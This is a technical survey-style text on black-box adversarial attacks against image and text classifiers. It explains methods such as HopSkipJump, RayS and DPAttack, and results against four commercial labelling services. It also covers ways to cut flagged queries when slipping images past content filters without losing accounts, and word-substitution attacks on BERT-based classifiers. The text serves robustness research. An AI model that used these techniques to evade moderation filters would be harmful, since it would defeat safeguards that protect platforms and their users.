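Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, does not estimate gradients. Its L-infinity version picks a square patch at a random place in the image, shifts the colours there up or down by the full budget, and sends the result to the model. It keeps the change only if the correct class's lead has shrunk. The squares become smaller as the search goes on. Because the attack doesn't need gradients, it also works on models whose gradients are zero or misleading, which is why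 AutoAttack includes it alongside three white-box attacks.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

A label carries much less information than a score. As long as the answer stays "cat", the tester cannot tell whether the last change brought the image closer to "dog". A small change alters the answer only near the decision boundary, so most label-only attacks start by finding an input near it.

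Wieland Brendel and colleagues introduced the idea with the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and takes random steps near the boundary, keeping those that bring it closer to the original. The attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023, *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*). Later attacks cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

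HopSkipJump, from 2020, is one of the best known. It replaces the random steps with an estimate of which way the boundary faces:

1. Find any misclassified point, however far it is from the original. Heavy noise or a photograph of something else will do.
2. Search along the straight line between that point and the original for the place where the label changes.
3. Add small random nudges to the boundary point and send each result to the model. Average the nudges, counting those that gave a wrong label as positive and those that gave the correct label as negative.
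4. Take a step in the averaged direction, further into the misclassified region, and go back to step 2 from there.

Step 2 is a binary search that starts by querying the midpoint of the line. If the model misclassifies the midpoint, a crossing lies in the half nearer the original. Otherwise, one lies in the other half. Each query halves the remaining stretch, so eight queries locate a crossing to within 1/256 of the line's length. The attack keeps the misclassified end of the final stretch, which is a valid adversarial example if it is within the perturbation budget.

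The average in step 3 is

(1/n) Σ φ(x′ + δu(i)) u(i),

where x′ is the boundary point, δ is the size of the nudges, and φ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the correct one. It has the same form as the score-based estimate, except that each query contributes only a sign.

The two-value classifier from the previous section shows how the distance shrinks. It labels the input (0.3, 0.4) class 1, because 2a − b is positive there. Suppose a tester who does not know the formula starts from (0, 1), a class 2 point 0.671 away in L2. The binary search finds a crossing near (0.25, 0.5), 0.112 from the input. Averaging enough nudges shows that class 2 lies towards lower a and higher b, and that a matters twice as much as b. A step of 0.112 in that direction leads to (0.15, 0.55). Searching back towards the input gives a crossing near (0.233, 0.467), at a distance of 0.094, and one more round reduces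 the distance to 0.091, compared with a true minimum of 0.089.

With a real image, step 3 takes most of the queries. HopSkipJump sends a hundred nudges at a time by default, which gives only a rough estimate of the direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions and an even rougher one in 150,000.

### Choosing only the signs

White-box attacks under an L-infinity budget often end with nearly every value changed by the full amount, up or down. RayS, which Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu published in 2020, therefore narrows its search to perturbations that change every value by the same amount, and looks for the best pattern of plus and minus signs. The two-value classifier has four possible patterns. The best one lowers a and raises b, and reaches the boundary when each value changes by 0.067, the exact L-infinity minimum.

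A CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² possible sign patterns, so RayS cannot try them all. It starts with a plus sign everywhere and flips the signs in large blocks, then in progressively smaller ones. After each flip, one query checks whether the new pattern still causes an error at the shortest distance found so far. If it does, a binary search measures the new distance. Otherwise, RayS undoes the flip and moves on.

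Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, prove under simplifying assumptions that this procedure approximates the signs of the gradient, which the fast gradient sign method computes directly from the model. They also show why the search needs structure. Cosine similarity measures how well two directions agree, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. The chance that a random pattern of d signs has a cosine similarity of at least ζ with the gradient is at most exp(−dζ²/2). For a CIFAR-10 image and a similarity of 0.1, the chance is at most about one in 4.7 million. Flipping blocks improves the odds because neighbouring pixels tend to have gradients of the same sign.

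Liu and colleagues' own attack, DPAttack, starts from a better pattern. Without querying the system, it measures how strongly coarse and fine detail vary across the image, generates random noise with the same mix, and takes the signs of that noise. On the ImageNet network ResNet50, the median distance to the boundary along such a pattern was 0.069, compared with 0.341 for ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.533 for the uniform pattern that RayS starts from. DPAttack then flips connected runs of equal signs, which RayS would cut across.

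### Borrowing another model

Transfer attacks can use very few queries, because the search runs on a substitute model that the tester has downloaded or trained. Biggio and colleagues ran the search on their substitute PDF detector. Among the networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested, the success rate varied widely from one pair of models to another.

Liu and colleagues note that attacks guided by a substitute model do much worse when its design differs from the target's, for instance when the substitute is a convolutional network and the target is a transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. One of their experiments shows the same effect. They tuned DPAttack's starting pattern to the level of detail at which ResNet50 is most sensitive. With 50 queries, this raised the success rate on ResNet50 by 8.5 percentage points but lowered it by 21 points on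 a transformer.

Transfer probably also works less well at small perturbation budgets such as 1/255, where Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks seemed to exploit flaws specific to one network. If a transferred image does not fool a service, the failure may be due to a poor substitute. A tester can combine the two approaches by using the substitute's gradient as a first guess and correcting it with queries to the real system.

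### Success rates depend on the query budget

A success rate from a black-box test means little without the number of queries used. Liu and colleagues attacked ResNet50 on 200 images with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and a range of query budgets. ADBA, one of the attacks they compared, is a later version of RayS that saves queries by comparing two flips with each other.

| Queries allowed per image | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
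|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tester who stopped RayS at 50 queries might conclude that the network resists most attacks, although an adversarial example exists within the budget for every image.

The success rates in the HopSkipJump column look too low. Debenedetti and colleagues also ran the attack on a ResNet50 and reached a median L-infinity distance of 8/255, or 0.031, after 3,591 queries. The attack therefore found an adversarial example within 0.031 for at least half of their images, whereas Liu and colleagues report success on 21% at the looser limit of 0.05. Liu and colleagues adjusted the number of nudges per round so that the attack could work with fewer than 100 queries, which may have made it less effective at larger budgets.

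Average query counts can mislead too, because researchers usually compute them over successful attacks only, so an attack that fails on every difficult image can still have a low average. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared their attack of the same name with RayS on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. RayS averaged 2,288 queries and GuidedRay 2,287, but RayS succeeded on 3.0% of images and GuidedRay on 30.4%.

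These were targeted attacks, which are much harder with labels alone because few large disturbances produce one particular label, even though almost any will produce some wrong label. GuidedRay therefore starts with a photograph that the model already places in the target class. It alters this photograph, for example by rotating or cropping it, and takes the signs of the difference between each variant and the original image. It tests each resulting pattern with one query. Once a pattern reaches the target class, GuidedRay uses RayS's block search to shorten the distance.

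With 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.03, and on 40.2% of ImageNet images at the very large budget of 0.2. Giving it 30 photographs of the target class instead of one raised the ImageNet figure to 77.4%. A threat model therefore needs to state both how many queries the attacker gets and which example images it has. On two CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks, GuidedRay succeeded on at most 5.7% of images. Other label-only attacks succeeded on 1.3% or less, which means much of the apparent robustness in those runs came from weaker searches.

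### Tests on four commercial image-labelling services

Liu and colleagues also tried DPAttack and ADBA on four commercial image-recognition services: Imagga, Google Cloud Vision, Tencent's DetectLabel Pro and Baidu's general image recognition. They used untargeted attacks on photographs drawn at random from ImageNet's validation set. The table gives each success rate and the median number of queries in successful attacks.

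| Service | ADBA, budget 0.05 | DPAttack, budget 0.05 | ADBA, budget 0.1 | DPAttack, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% (61) | 100% (23) | 99% (41) | 100% (16) |
| Google | 53% (26) | 100% (21) | 68% (24) | 100% (15) |
| Tencent | 33% (25) | 75% (23) | 56% (33) | 97% (17) |
| Baidu | 65% (25) | 90% (21) | 80% (24) | 99% (16) |

The researchers could not see how the systems worked, but about twenty queries were enough to change the answer for most photographs. At a few cents or less per query, the test would be very cheap.

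These budgets, however, are larger than the customary 8/255. A limit of 0.1 lets every colour value change by up to 25 steps out of 255, about three times the customary limit, and 0.05 is about 1.6 times that limit. Changes of that size may be visible. They also require little searching. On ResNet50, DPAttack's starting pattern alone crossed the boundary at a median distance of 0.069, well below 0.1. The services seem to behave similarly, since a version of DPAttack that skips some preliminary queries needed a median of only four queries on Imagga at a budget of 0.1. These results therefore do not show how well the services would resist attacks limited to 8/255.

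Liu and colleagues do not state how many photographs they sent to each service. Their other tests used 200, but the success rates here are all whole percentages, which could mean they sent 100 to each service or rounded the results. If they sent 100, a rate of 75% would have a margin of error of roughly eight or nine points.

They also give no query limit for these tests. On three of the services, ADBA's successful attacks at the 0.05 budget took 26 to 28 queries on average. It averaged 32 on ResNet50 with a limit of 50, so the limit on these services was probably low. On Imagga the average was 105, so the limit there must have been higher. ADBA's success rates of 33% on Tencent and 83% on Imagga may therefore differ as much because of the limits as because of the models.

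Deciding what counts as a changed outcome is the hardest part. With CIFAR-10, any label except the correct one is an error. A commercial service, however, may return several labels for a photograph of a cat, such as "cat", "whiskers", "mammal" and "pet". If an attack moves "whiskers" to the top and "cat" to second place, the top label has changed, but every label on the list is still true. A stricter rule would count the attack as a success only if the new top label is false, or only if no label on the list still describes a cat.

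Liu and colleagues' general rule is that an attack succeeds if it changes the top label, but they do not say how they scored lists of labels. If they applied the same rule, some of their successes may be harmless changes of order. The right rule depends on what the customer does with the answer. A change of order would affect a shop that files photographs under the first label, but might not affect a search engine that indexes the whole list.

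### When some queries cost more than others

A company that tests its own filter can send as many images as it likes. An outsider who tries to get forbidden images past the same filter faces a different problem, because the filter flags every failed attempt. A few flagged uploads can lead to a suspended account, whereas an upload that passes costs almost nothing. The filter's owner may also look for series of similar queries. Debenedetti and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers should therefore count flagged queries separately, and proposed the formula

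cost = (all queries) × c₀ + (flagged queries) × c₁,

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c₁ is the extra cost of a flagged one.

Several existing attacks were tested on a ResNet50, and every query that still returned the original class was counted as flagged. At least half of each attack's queries were flagged. HopSkipJump used a median of 3,591 queries, of which 1,789 were flagged. RayS needed only 328 queries to reach the same distance, but 244 of them (74%) were flagged. RayS is therefore about eleven times as efficient as HopSkipJump when all queries are counted, but only about seven times as efficient when only flagged queries are counted.

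Binary search is one reason for the high share, because it cuts the line in the middle and about half of its queries land on the flagged side. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced it with a search that starts at the misclassified end and moves towards the original in small steps until the filter flags a query. On a line with 256 positions, binary search takes eight queries, about four of them flagged. The step-by-step search takes about 128 on average, but only the last is flagged. The step-by-step search is better if a flagged query is more than about 41 times as undesirable as an unflagged one.

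Changes of this kind reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The modified RayS made 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flagged queries, with a moderate increase in unflagged ones (2.1 to 3.4 times more). It also got past a commercial detector of sexually explicit images with 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original.

HopSkipJump was harder to adapt because it spends most of its queries on nudges around the boundary. Each nudge yields only one answer, so the tester can't get more information from a flagged one. The researchers replaced the nudges with distance measurements, which cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied unflagged ones by 350 to 1,400. They estimate that this is worthwhile only if one flagged query is about as bad for the tester as 1,000 ordinary ones.

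Unflagged queries can use up accounts too. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, illustrate this with the social network X, where an account can make 2,400 posts a day and loses access after perhaps ten violations. An attacker using an ordinary label-only attack would lose the account after about 20 posts. The modified HopSkipJump makes around a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. An attacker who opened a new account each time the daily limit ran out would need about 400 accounts for the unflagged queries, compared with ten for the flagged ones.

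*A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, works for any ratio c between the cost of a flagged query and that of an unflagged one. The search tests the point 1/(c + 1) of the way along the line from the misclassified end. With equal costs, this is binary search. With c = 9, the point is a tenth of the way along, so most queries are not flagged, and one that is flagged rules out nine tenths of the line. As c grows without limit, the method turns into the step-by-step search. At c = 1,000, the total cost of binary search was about 2.5 times that of the uneven split.

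Salmani and colleagues also found a way to keep HopSkipJump's nudges. They centre the nudges slightly inside the misclassified region, so that fewer are flagged, and give the flagged ones more weight in the average. If nine nudges in ten go unflagged, each flagged one counts nine times as much as an unflagged one.

They measured the benefit by giving the original and modified attacks the same query limit for each image, with flagged queries counting more toward it. On one ImageNet network, when flagged queries counted 1,000 times as much as others, the changes reduced HopSkipJump's median L2 distance from 23.72 to 12.28. When flagged queries counted twice as much, the distance fell only slightly, from 2.24 to 2.13. The modified attacks also beat Debenedetti and colleagues' version of HopSkipJump when only flagged queries counted, the case for which that version was designed.

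## When does a changed input still count as the same input?

An attack that changes a classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog" has exposed an error only if the picture still shows a cat. If the attack has changed the picture so much that people also see a dog, the new answer is right. The correct label for a photograph is the one people would give, while the label for a program or web page depends on what it does. Checking thousands of altered inputs this way takes a lot of work, so most testers instead set a small limit on how much an input may change and assume that every input within that limit keeps its original label.

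### Where the 8/255 budget comes from

The usual limit on changes to small colour photographs, 8/255 in L-infinity, is a convention. Madry and colleagues used it for CIFAR-10 in 2018, and most later studies kept it. *SORA* (2026), a study of faster adversarial training, used 8/255 for most of its image collections because earlier work had done so, but lowered it to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue to avoid accidentally changing the true label. Other researchers have set limits by eye. In *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), they judged that changes of 16/255 to CIFAR-10 images were barely detectable, and that beyond 30/255 a person would no longer recognise the class.

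Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, illustrated a better justification for choosing L-infinity with handwritten digits. These are greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A 7 and a 9 in the collection are only 3.21 apart in L2. Fading the 7 by raising the black background to 0.3 and lowering the white strokes to 0.7 leaves it readable, but the change has an L2 length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. By L2, then, the 9 is much closer to the original 7 than the faded copy is. The 9 is also closer by L0 and L1. By L-infinity, the faded copy is closer, at a distance of 0.3, while the 9 is almost 1 away because some pixels switch from black to white. Goodfellow added that L0 and L1 can do better on other examples.

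### Why changes of equal size can look different

A norm adds up or compares the changes to individual values, regardless of where they are or what they depict. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show a photograph of a goldfinch and a perturbation with an L2 length of 19 that replaces the bird with a pineapple. Random noise of the same length, spread over the whole photograph, leaves the bird intact, and they describe this noise as imperceptible. L-infinity has the same problem. They cite earlier work in which a patterned change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, although random changes of that size mean nothing to a viewer.

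Researchers therefore often report a perceptual measure as well. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two images x and y in small windows. For each window it combines the average brightness μ, the variance σ² (a measure of contrast) and the covariance σ(xy), which is high when both images get lighter and darker in the same places:

SSIM = [(2μ(x)μ(y) + c₁)(2σ(xy) + c₂)] / [(μ(x)² + μ(y)² + c₁)(σ(x)² + σ(y)² + c₂)].

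The small constants c₁ and c₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1, prevent division by very small numbers. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

The formula shows what SSIM captures that norms miss. Take a window with an average brightness of 0.5 and change every pixel by exactly 8/255. The four norms have the same value whichever pixels go up and whichever go down, but SSIM does not:

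| Change of 8/255 at every pixel | Standard deviation of the original window | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels brighter | any | 0.998 |
| Half up, half down, at random | 0.2 (strong texture, such as fur) | 0.99 |
| Half up, half down, at random | 0.05 (mild texture) | 0.86 |
| Half up, half down, at random | 0.01 (nearly flat, such as clear sky) | 0.53 |

This matches experience, since speckles are easy to see in a clear sky and hard to see in fur.

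LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a neural network trained to classify photographs and takes the differences between their internal values at several layers. It squares these differences, weights them by feature type and averages them over the image, so identical images score 0. Its developers fitted the weights to people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original.

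*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that perturbations of 8/255 had an LPIPS score comparable to that of a two-pixel crop followed by resizing, though close inspection revealed the perturbation in a minority of images. A crop shifts the picture slightly, while an attack adds a faint pattern to it, so quite different changes can have similar LPIPS scores.

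No distance measure is likely to match human labels perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different one. They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as classifying perfectly, because anyone who had one could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

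### Whether viewers notice the change

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and asked them to spot altered photographs of birds. Each person judged 50 images, consisting of ten original photographs and four copies of each, altered at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants nearly always missed the smallest changes, but they spotted more than half of the images altered at 4/255 and over 80% of those altered at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that robustness to small changes deserves more attention, because a person checking a system's inputs could catch the larger ones.

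Other studies found much lower detection rates. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared pairs of face photographs and said which one was altered, or that the two were the same. At 4/255 they did no better than chance, even with the original for comparison. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants sorted 50 images, half of them altered, into "perturbed" and "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

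The difference between 27.4% and over 80% at the same budget probably has several causes. Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants examples of altered images, and each person saw the same bird five times, which makes differences easier to spot. The studies also used different photographs and different attacks. The choice of attack can matter a great deal, even at the same budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports a test in which ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all limited to 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These figures rank the attacks but are not detection rates, because all 40 images were altered and everyone had to choose exactly half.

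A detection rate should also be reported with a false-alarm rate. If viewers flag a quarter of the untouched images, flagging 27.4% of the altered ones shows almost no ability to tell them apart. *SCOOTER* (2025) describes a more careful design for changes not limited by any norm. Each participant rates 106 images on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real", so an unsure viewer does not have to guess. The set mixes real and altered images, chosen at random so that a person may never see two versions of the same picture. Six of the items are attention checks, such as an obviously modified image, and participants who fail them are excluded.

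### Whether people keep the original label

An image can keep its correct label even when the change is visible. Someone who notices faint speckles on a photograph of a horse still sees a horse. Since at least 2015, researchers have tested whether people can still identify altered images, separately from whether they notice the changes. That year, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* reported a study of 349 people recruited through the online service Mechanical Turk. In the part that varied how strongly the attack changed each pixel, 203 participants recognised 96% of the images as digits and named 95% correctly.

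For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the assumption that altered images keep their labels is only roughly true. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that still labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly after AutoAttack. Three members of the research team then labelled the 2,629 altered images that the classifier got wrong, as well as the originals. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images.

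Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid, about 7% of the full test set. Some no longer showed anything clear. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the classifier, because the attack had changed the image to show a recognisable object of the wrong class. Removing all the invalid images raises the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

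They also estimated that people would average 90.46% accuracy on the whole altered test set, assuming they labeled the other 7,371 images correctly. A classifier could therefore get a perfect score only by giving some images labels that people no longer consider right. The exact figure is uncertain because the three raters, who work on the project, are a small and unrepresentative group. The images also came from an attack on an unusually robust classifier, and earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that images made to fool robust networks fool people more easily. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with changes that look like noise, so it probably produces fewer invalid images.

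### Whether the changes also influence people

Even when people keep the original label, a perturbation may push their perception slightly towards the wrong class. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested this in five experiments in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). In the first, 38 people saw each image briefly and chose between its true class and the class the attack targeted. The control images carried the same perturbation turned upside down, which kept its size but destroyed most of its effect on networks. People's error rate was an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the attacked images. But the budget was large, at 32/255, so the perturbation may simply have hidden important details.

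The next three experiments used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, unlimited viewing time and almost 400 people each. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph and chose the copy that looked more like a named class. In the most informative version, the attack had pushed the two copies towards different classes. For example, one copy of an omelette photograph was pushed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants were sometimes asked which copy looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. If they had been choosing the more distorted copy, they would have chosen the same copy both times.

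At a budget of 2/255, people chose the copy that matched the attack's target 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A neural network that was not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. The human effect was statistically reliable and grew with the budget, but it appeared only when neither option conflicted with the true class. When people had to classify a single altered image, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255. The experiments therefore support the usual assumption about labels for ordinary photographs, but they also show that the perturbations can influence people's choices.

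In the fifth experiment, people compared images perturbed using convolutional networks with images perturbed using transformers, and tended to choose the transformer images as more like the target class. The transformer perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, which suggests that people respond to faint changes in shape.

An earlier dispute shows how much such results depend on what people are shown and asked. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give to images designed to fool it, including some that looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and fell to near chance when they controlled which images and answer options people saw. Some participants seemed to make educated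 guesses from colour or other superficial features. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having people compare two slightly changed copies of the same natural photograph.

### When the label changes but the model's answer does not

Robustness tests count a model as correct if it keeps its original answer for every change within the budget. This is a mistake if one of those changes alters the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues looked for such cases, which they call invariance adversarial examples. In one, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into what people read as a 5, but some robust models still classified it as a 3.

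An automatic method took each digit, found the most similar training image of a different class after small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards it within the budget. For the L0 version, the method divided the difference between the two images into clusters of pixels and kept only the clusters needed to change the digit. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label.

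| How the digit was altered | Limit | Share with a new human label |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically, L0 | no fixed limit; successful changes averaged 26 pixels | 55% |
| Automatically, L-infinity | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, L-infinity | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatically, L-infinity | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, L-infinity | 0.4 | 88% |

One of the tested models had a mathematical proof that it would label at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples with that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, the match was 12%. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as the right answer, and people labeled many of the changed digits differently.

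Making a model more robust to small input changes also made it more likely to miss changes that led people to relabel the input. On the automatically generated examples at 0.3 that people had relabeled, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist PGD at 0.3 never did. The set was small, but other robust models also did worse than the ordinary network.

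No single L2 budget can include the faded 7 without also including a real 9. The faded copy was 8.4 away from the original 7, while the 9 was only 3.21 away. A model tested only up to a distance of 3 might still fail on the faded copy, although it is still a 7. A model that gives the same answer everywhere within 8.4 of the original 7 must call the 9 a 7. Other norms have the same weakness on other images.

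Budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times 8/255, and researchers use them only for simple black-and-white digits. For photographs, the evidence is less direct. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which L-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images which show that some labels already change at 8/255.

### Attacks that replace words

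A tester can raise a pixel value by 0.01 but can't change a word by such a small amount. Readers can see every word, so they usually notice when a sentence has been altered. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), they may notice a changed letter without changing their judgement of the text. Testers of text classifiers therefore ask whether a change preserves the meaning and, above all, the correct label.

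Most attacks search word by word:

1. Leave out each word in turn and query the classifier. The words whose removal most reduces its confidence in the correct label go to the top of the list.
2. Collect possible replacements for the top word, such as synonyms or words that a language model predicts for the gap.
3. Discard replacements that change the meaning too much or make the sentence read badly.
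4. Query the classifier with each remaining version. Stop if the label changes. Otherwise keep the most damaging replacement and go on to the next word.

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that "a warm and funny film" is a positive review. An attack leaves out each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the confidence falls. Leaving out "funny" lowers it the most, to 70%, so the attack replaces that word first. Changing "funny" to "amusing" lowers the confidence to 60%, and then changing "warm" to "tender" lowers it to 45%, which changes the label to negative. A reader would still call "a tender and amusing film" praise. The ranking took five queries, one for each word, and each replacement took one more.

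Some attacks rewrite the whole sentence. In an example from VentureBeat's *Researchers develop sentence rewriting technique to fool text classifiers*, a classifier filed the headline "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" under "World", but filed the rewritten version, "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", under "Business".

As with images, edits chosen without a search reveal little about a classifier's robustness. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a spam filter for text messages and applied a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages. They replaced letters with digits ("netw0rk cust0mer"), added spaces and appended a polite phrase. The edited messages were still clearly spam, and the filter's classification never changed.

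### The MIT study of single-word changes

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports that many sentences produced by existing attacks differed from the original by a single word. Single-word changes made up 66% of one method's successful attacks on a collection of film reviews. The same words also recurred. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made a classifier mistake business news for technology news.

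A word's flip capability is the share of correctly classified sentences whose label changes when that word replaces some other word in the sentence. Measuring it exactly means trying every word in every position of every sentence. For a classifier based on the language model BERT, with a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, this took 197 hours on a graphics processor for news articles and 115 hours for film reviews. The average word could change the label of about 9% of the news articles and 16% of the reviews. The most powerful 0.1% of the vocabulary, or about 30 words, could change as many as 38.7% of the articles and 49.4% of the reviews.

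*A New Way to Test How Well AI Systems Classify Text*, an MIT News article by Chandler (2025), says that this tiny share of words accounts for almost half of all the reversals in some applications. The paper's figure is instead the share of sentences that such words can change. Nearly all the other words can change some sentences too, so the top 30 words need not cause half of all reversals.

Flip capability counts label changes that are not errors. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a film review should change the label, and Xu and colleagues note that the measure ignores both meaning and fluency. It can be used to find candidate adversarial examples, but a separate check is needed to determine which ones count.

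To avoid trying every word each time, they use the gradient. A classifier first turns each word w into a list of numbers, e(w). They cover position k in the sentence with a neutral mask and estimate the effect of putting w there as

log p(y | w at k) ≈ log p(y | mask at k) + g · (e(w) − e(mask)),

where y is the correct label and g is the gradient of the log probability at that position. One backward pass per position then gives estimates for the whole vocabulary, and they query the classifier only with the most promising words. Their attack, SP-Attack, keeps the 50 most powerful words and tries them in different positions of a new sentence. It succeeded on 82.7% of the news articles and 93.5% of the reviews.

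### How well automatic meaning checks agree with people

In the MIT News article, Kalyan Veeramachaneni, the study's senior author, describes using a second large language model to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. If it rates them as equivalent but the classifier labels them differently, the pair counts as an adversarial example. The paper's measurements use an older method, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each sentence into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. An attack counts as successful only if the cosine similarity between the original and altered sentences is above 0.8. A BERT model also measures how natural the new sentence is, and SP-Attack uses both scores to choose among the sentences that change the label.

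Xu and colleagues asked people to judge whether altered sentences still deserved their original labels and to rate their similarity to the originals on a five-point scale. TextFooler and CLARE are earlier attacks that can change several words.

| Text | Attack | Similarity (out of 5) | Original label still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | TextFooler | 3.40 | 80% |
| News | CLARE | 3.37 | 82% |
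| News | SP-Attack | 3.47 | 87% |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 3.93 | 69% |
| Film reviews | CLARE | 3.96 | 83% |
| Film reviews | SP-Attack | 4.02 | 93% |

The raters found that between 7% and 31% of the altered sentences no longer had their original label, depending on the attack and the text. If the same rates hold for all successful attacks, TextFooler's success rate on film reviews falls from 72.4% to about 50%, and SP-Attack's from 93.5% to about 87%. The TextFooler ratings also show that greater similarity doesn't guarantee better label preservation. The raters judged its altered reviews closer to the originals than its altered news articles, but the reviews lost their label more often. A review's label can depend on one adjective, so changing that word can reverse the label while leaving the sentence similar overall.

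A higher similarity threshold would remove some of these false successes, but it would also discard valid ones. A large language model may judge meaning better than the sentence encoder, but the table does not measure that. A tester who uses one would still need to compare a sample of its judgments with people's, and should ask it about the label ("Is this still a positive review?") as well as general similarity.

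### What can change in tables and security data

People don't judge by eye whether a row of network measurements looks natural, so imperceptibility means little for tabular data. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) notes that norms approximate human perception for images, but for other data they are a more or less arbitrary limit on the attacker. The tester has to check whether the altered row could describe something real, and whether the same label would still be correct for it.

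This constrains the attacker in several ways. Some fields cannot be changed at all, such as a measurement taken by someone else's equipment. Others accept only certain values, such as whole numbers for a count, or 0 and 1 for a yes/no answer. Some fields depend on one another. If a connection lasts 10 seconds and carries 20 packets, its rate is 2 packets per second, so changing only the rate to 2.4 produces a connection that cannot exist. Finally, the altered file or page must still work. Malware must still run, and a phishing page must still persuade visitors to hand over their passwords. Biggio and colleagues met this constraint by only adding keywords to their PDF files.

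For network traffic, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* added limits that kept each feature within the range of values already seen for a particular class, both while searching and when projecting the result. This rules out absurd values, but the result can still be an impossible combination, such as a duration, a packet count and a rate that are each ordinary but inconsistent with one another.

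The phishing and intrusion tests by Rajhans and Khawarey had no such constraints. They rescaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, then let the attack move every feature independently by up to 0.3. Some phishing features have names such as "InsecureForms", which suggests a yes/no answer, and "NumDash", which suggests a count of dashes in the web address.

If a share p of websites has a yes/no feature, the feature's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is never more than 0.5. Switching from no to yes therefore moves the rescaled value by at least 2, but the budget is only 0.3. Within that budget, the attack can raise a 0 to at most 0.15, a value no website can have. The fast gradient sign method moves every feature that has a nonzero gradient by the full budget, so one such yes/no feature is enough to make the whole altered row impossible. Similarly, adding one dash to a count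 fits the budget only if the count's standard deviation is more than about 3.3.

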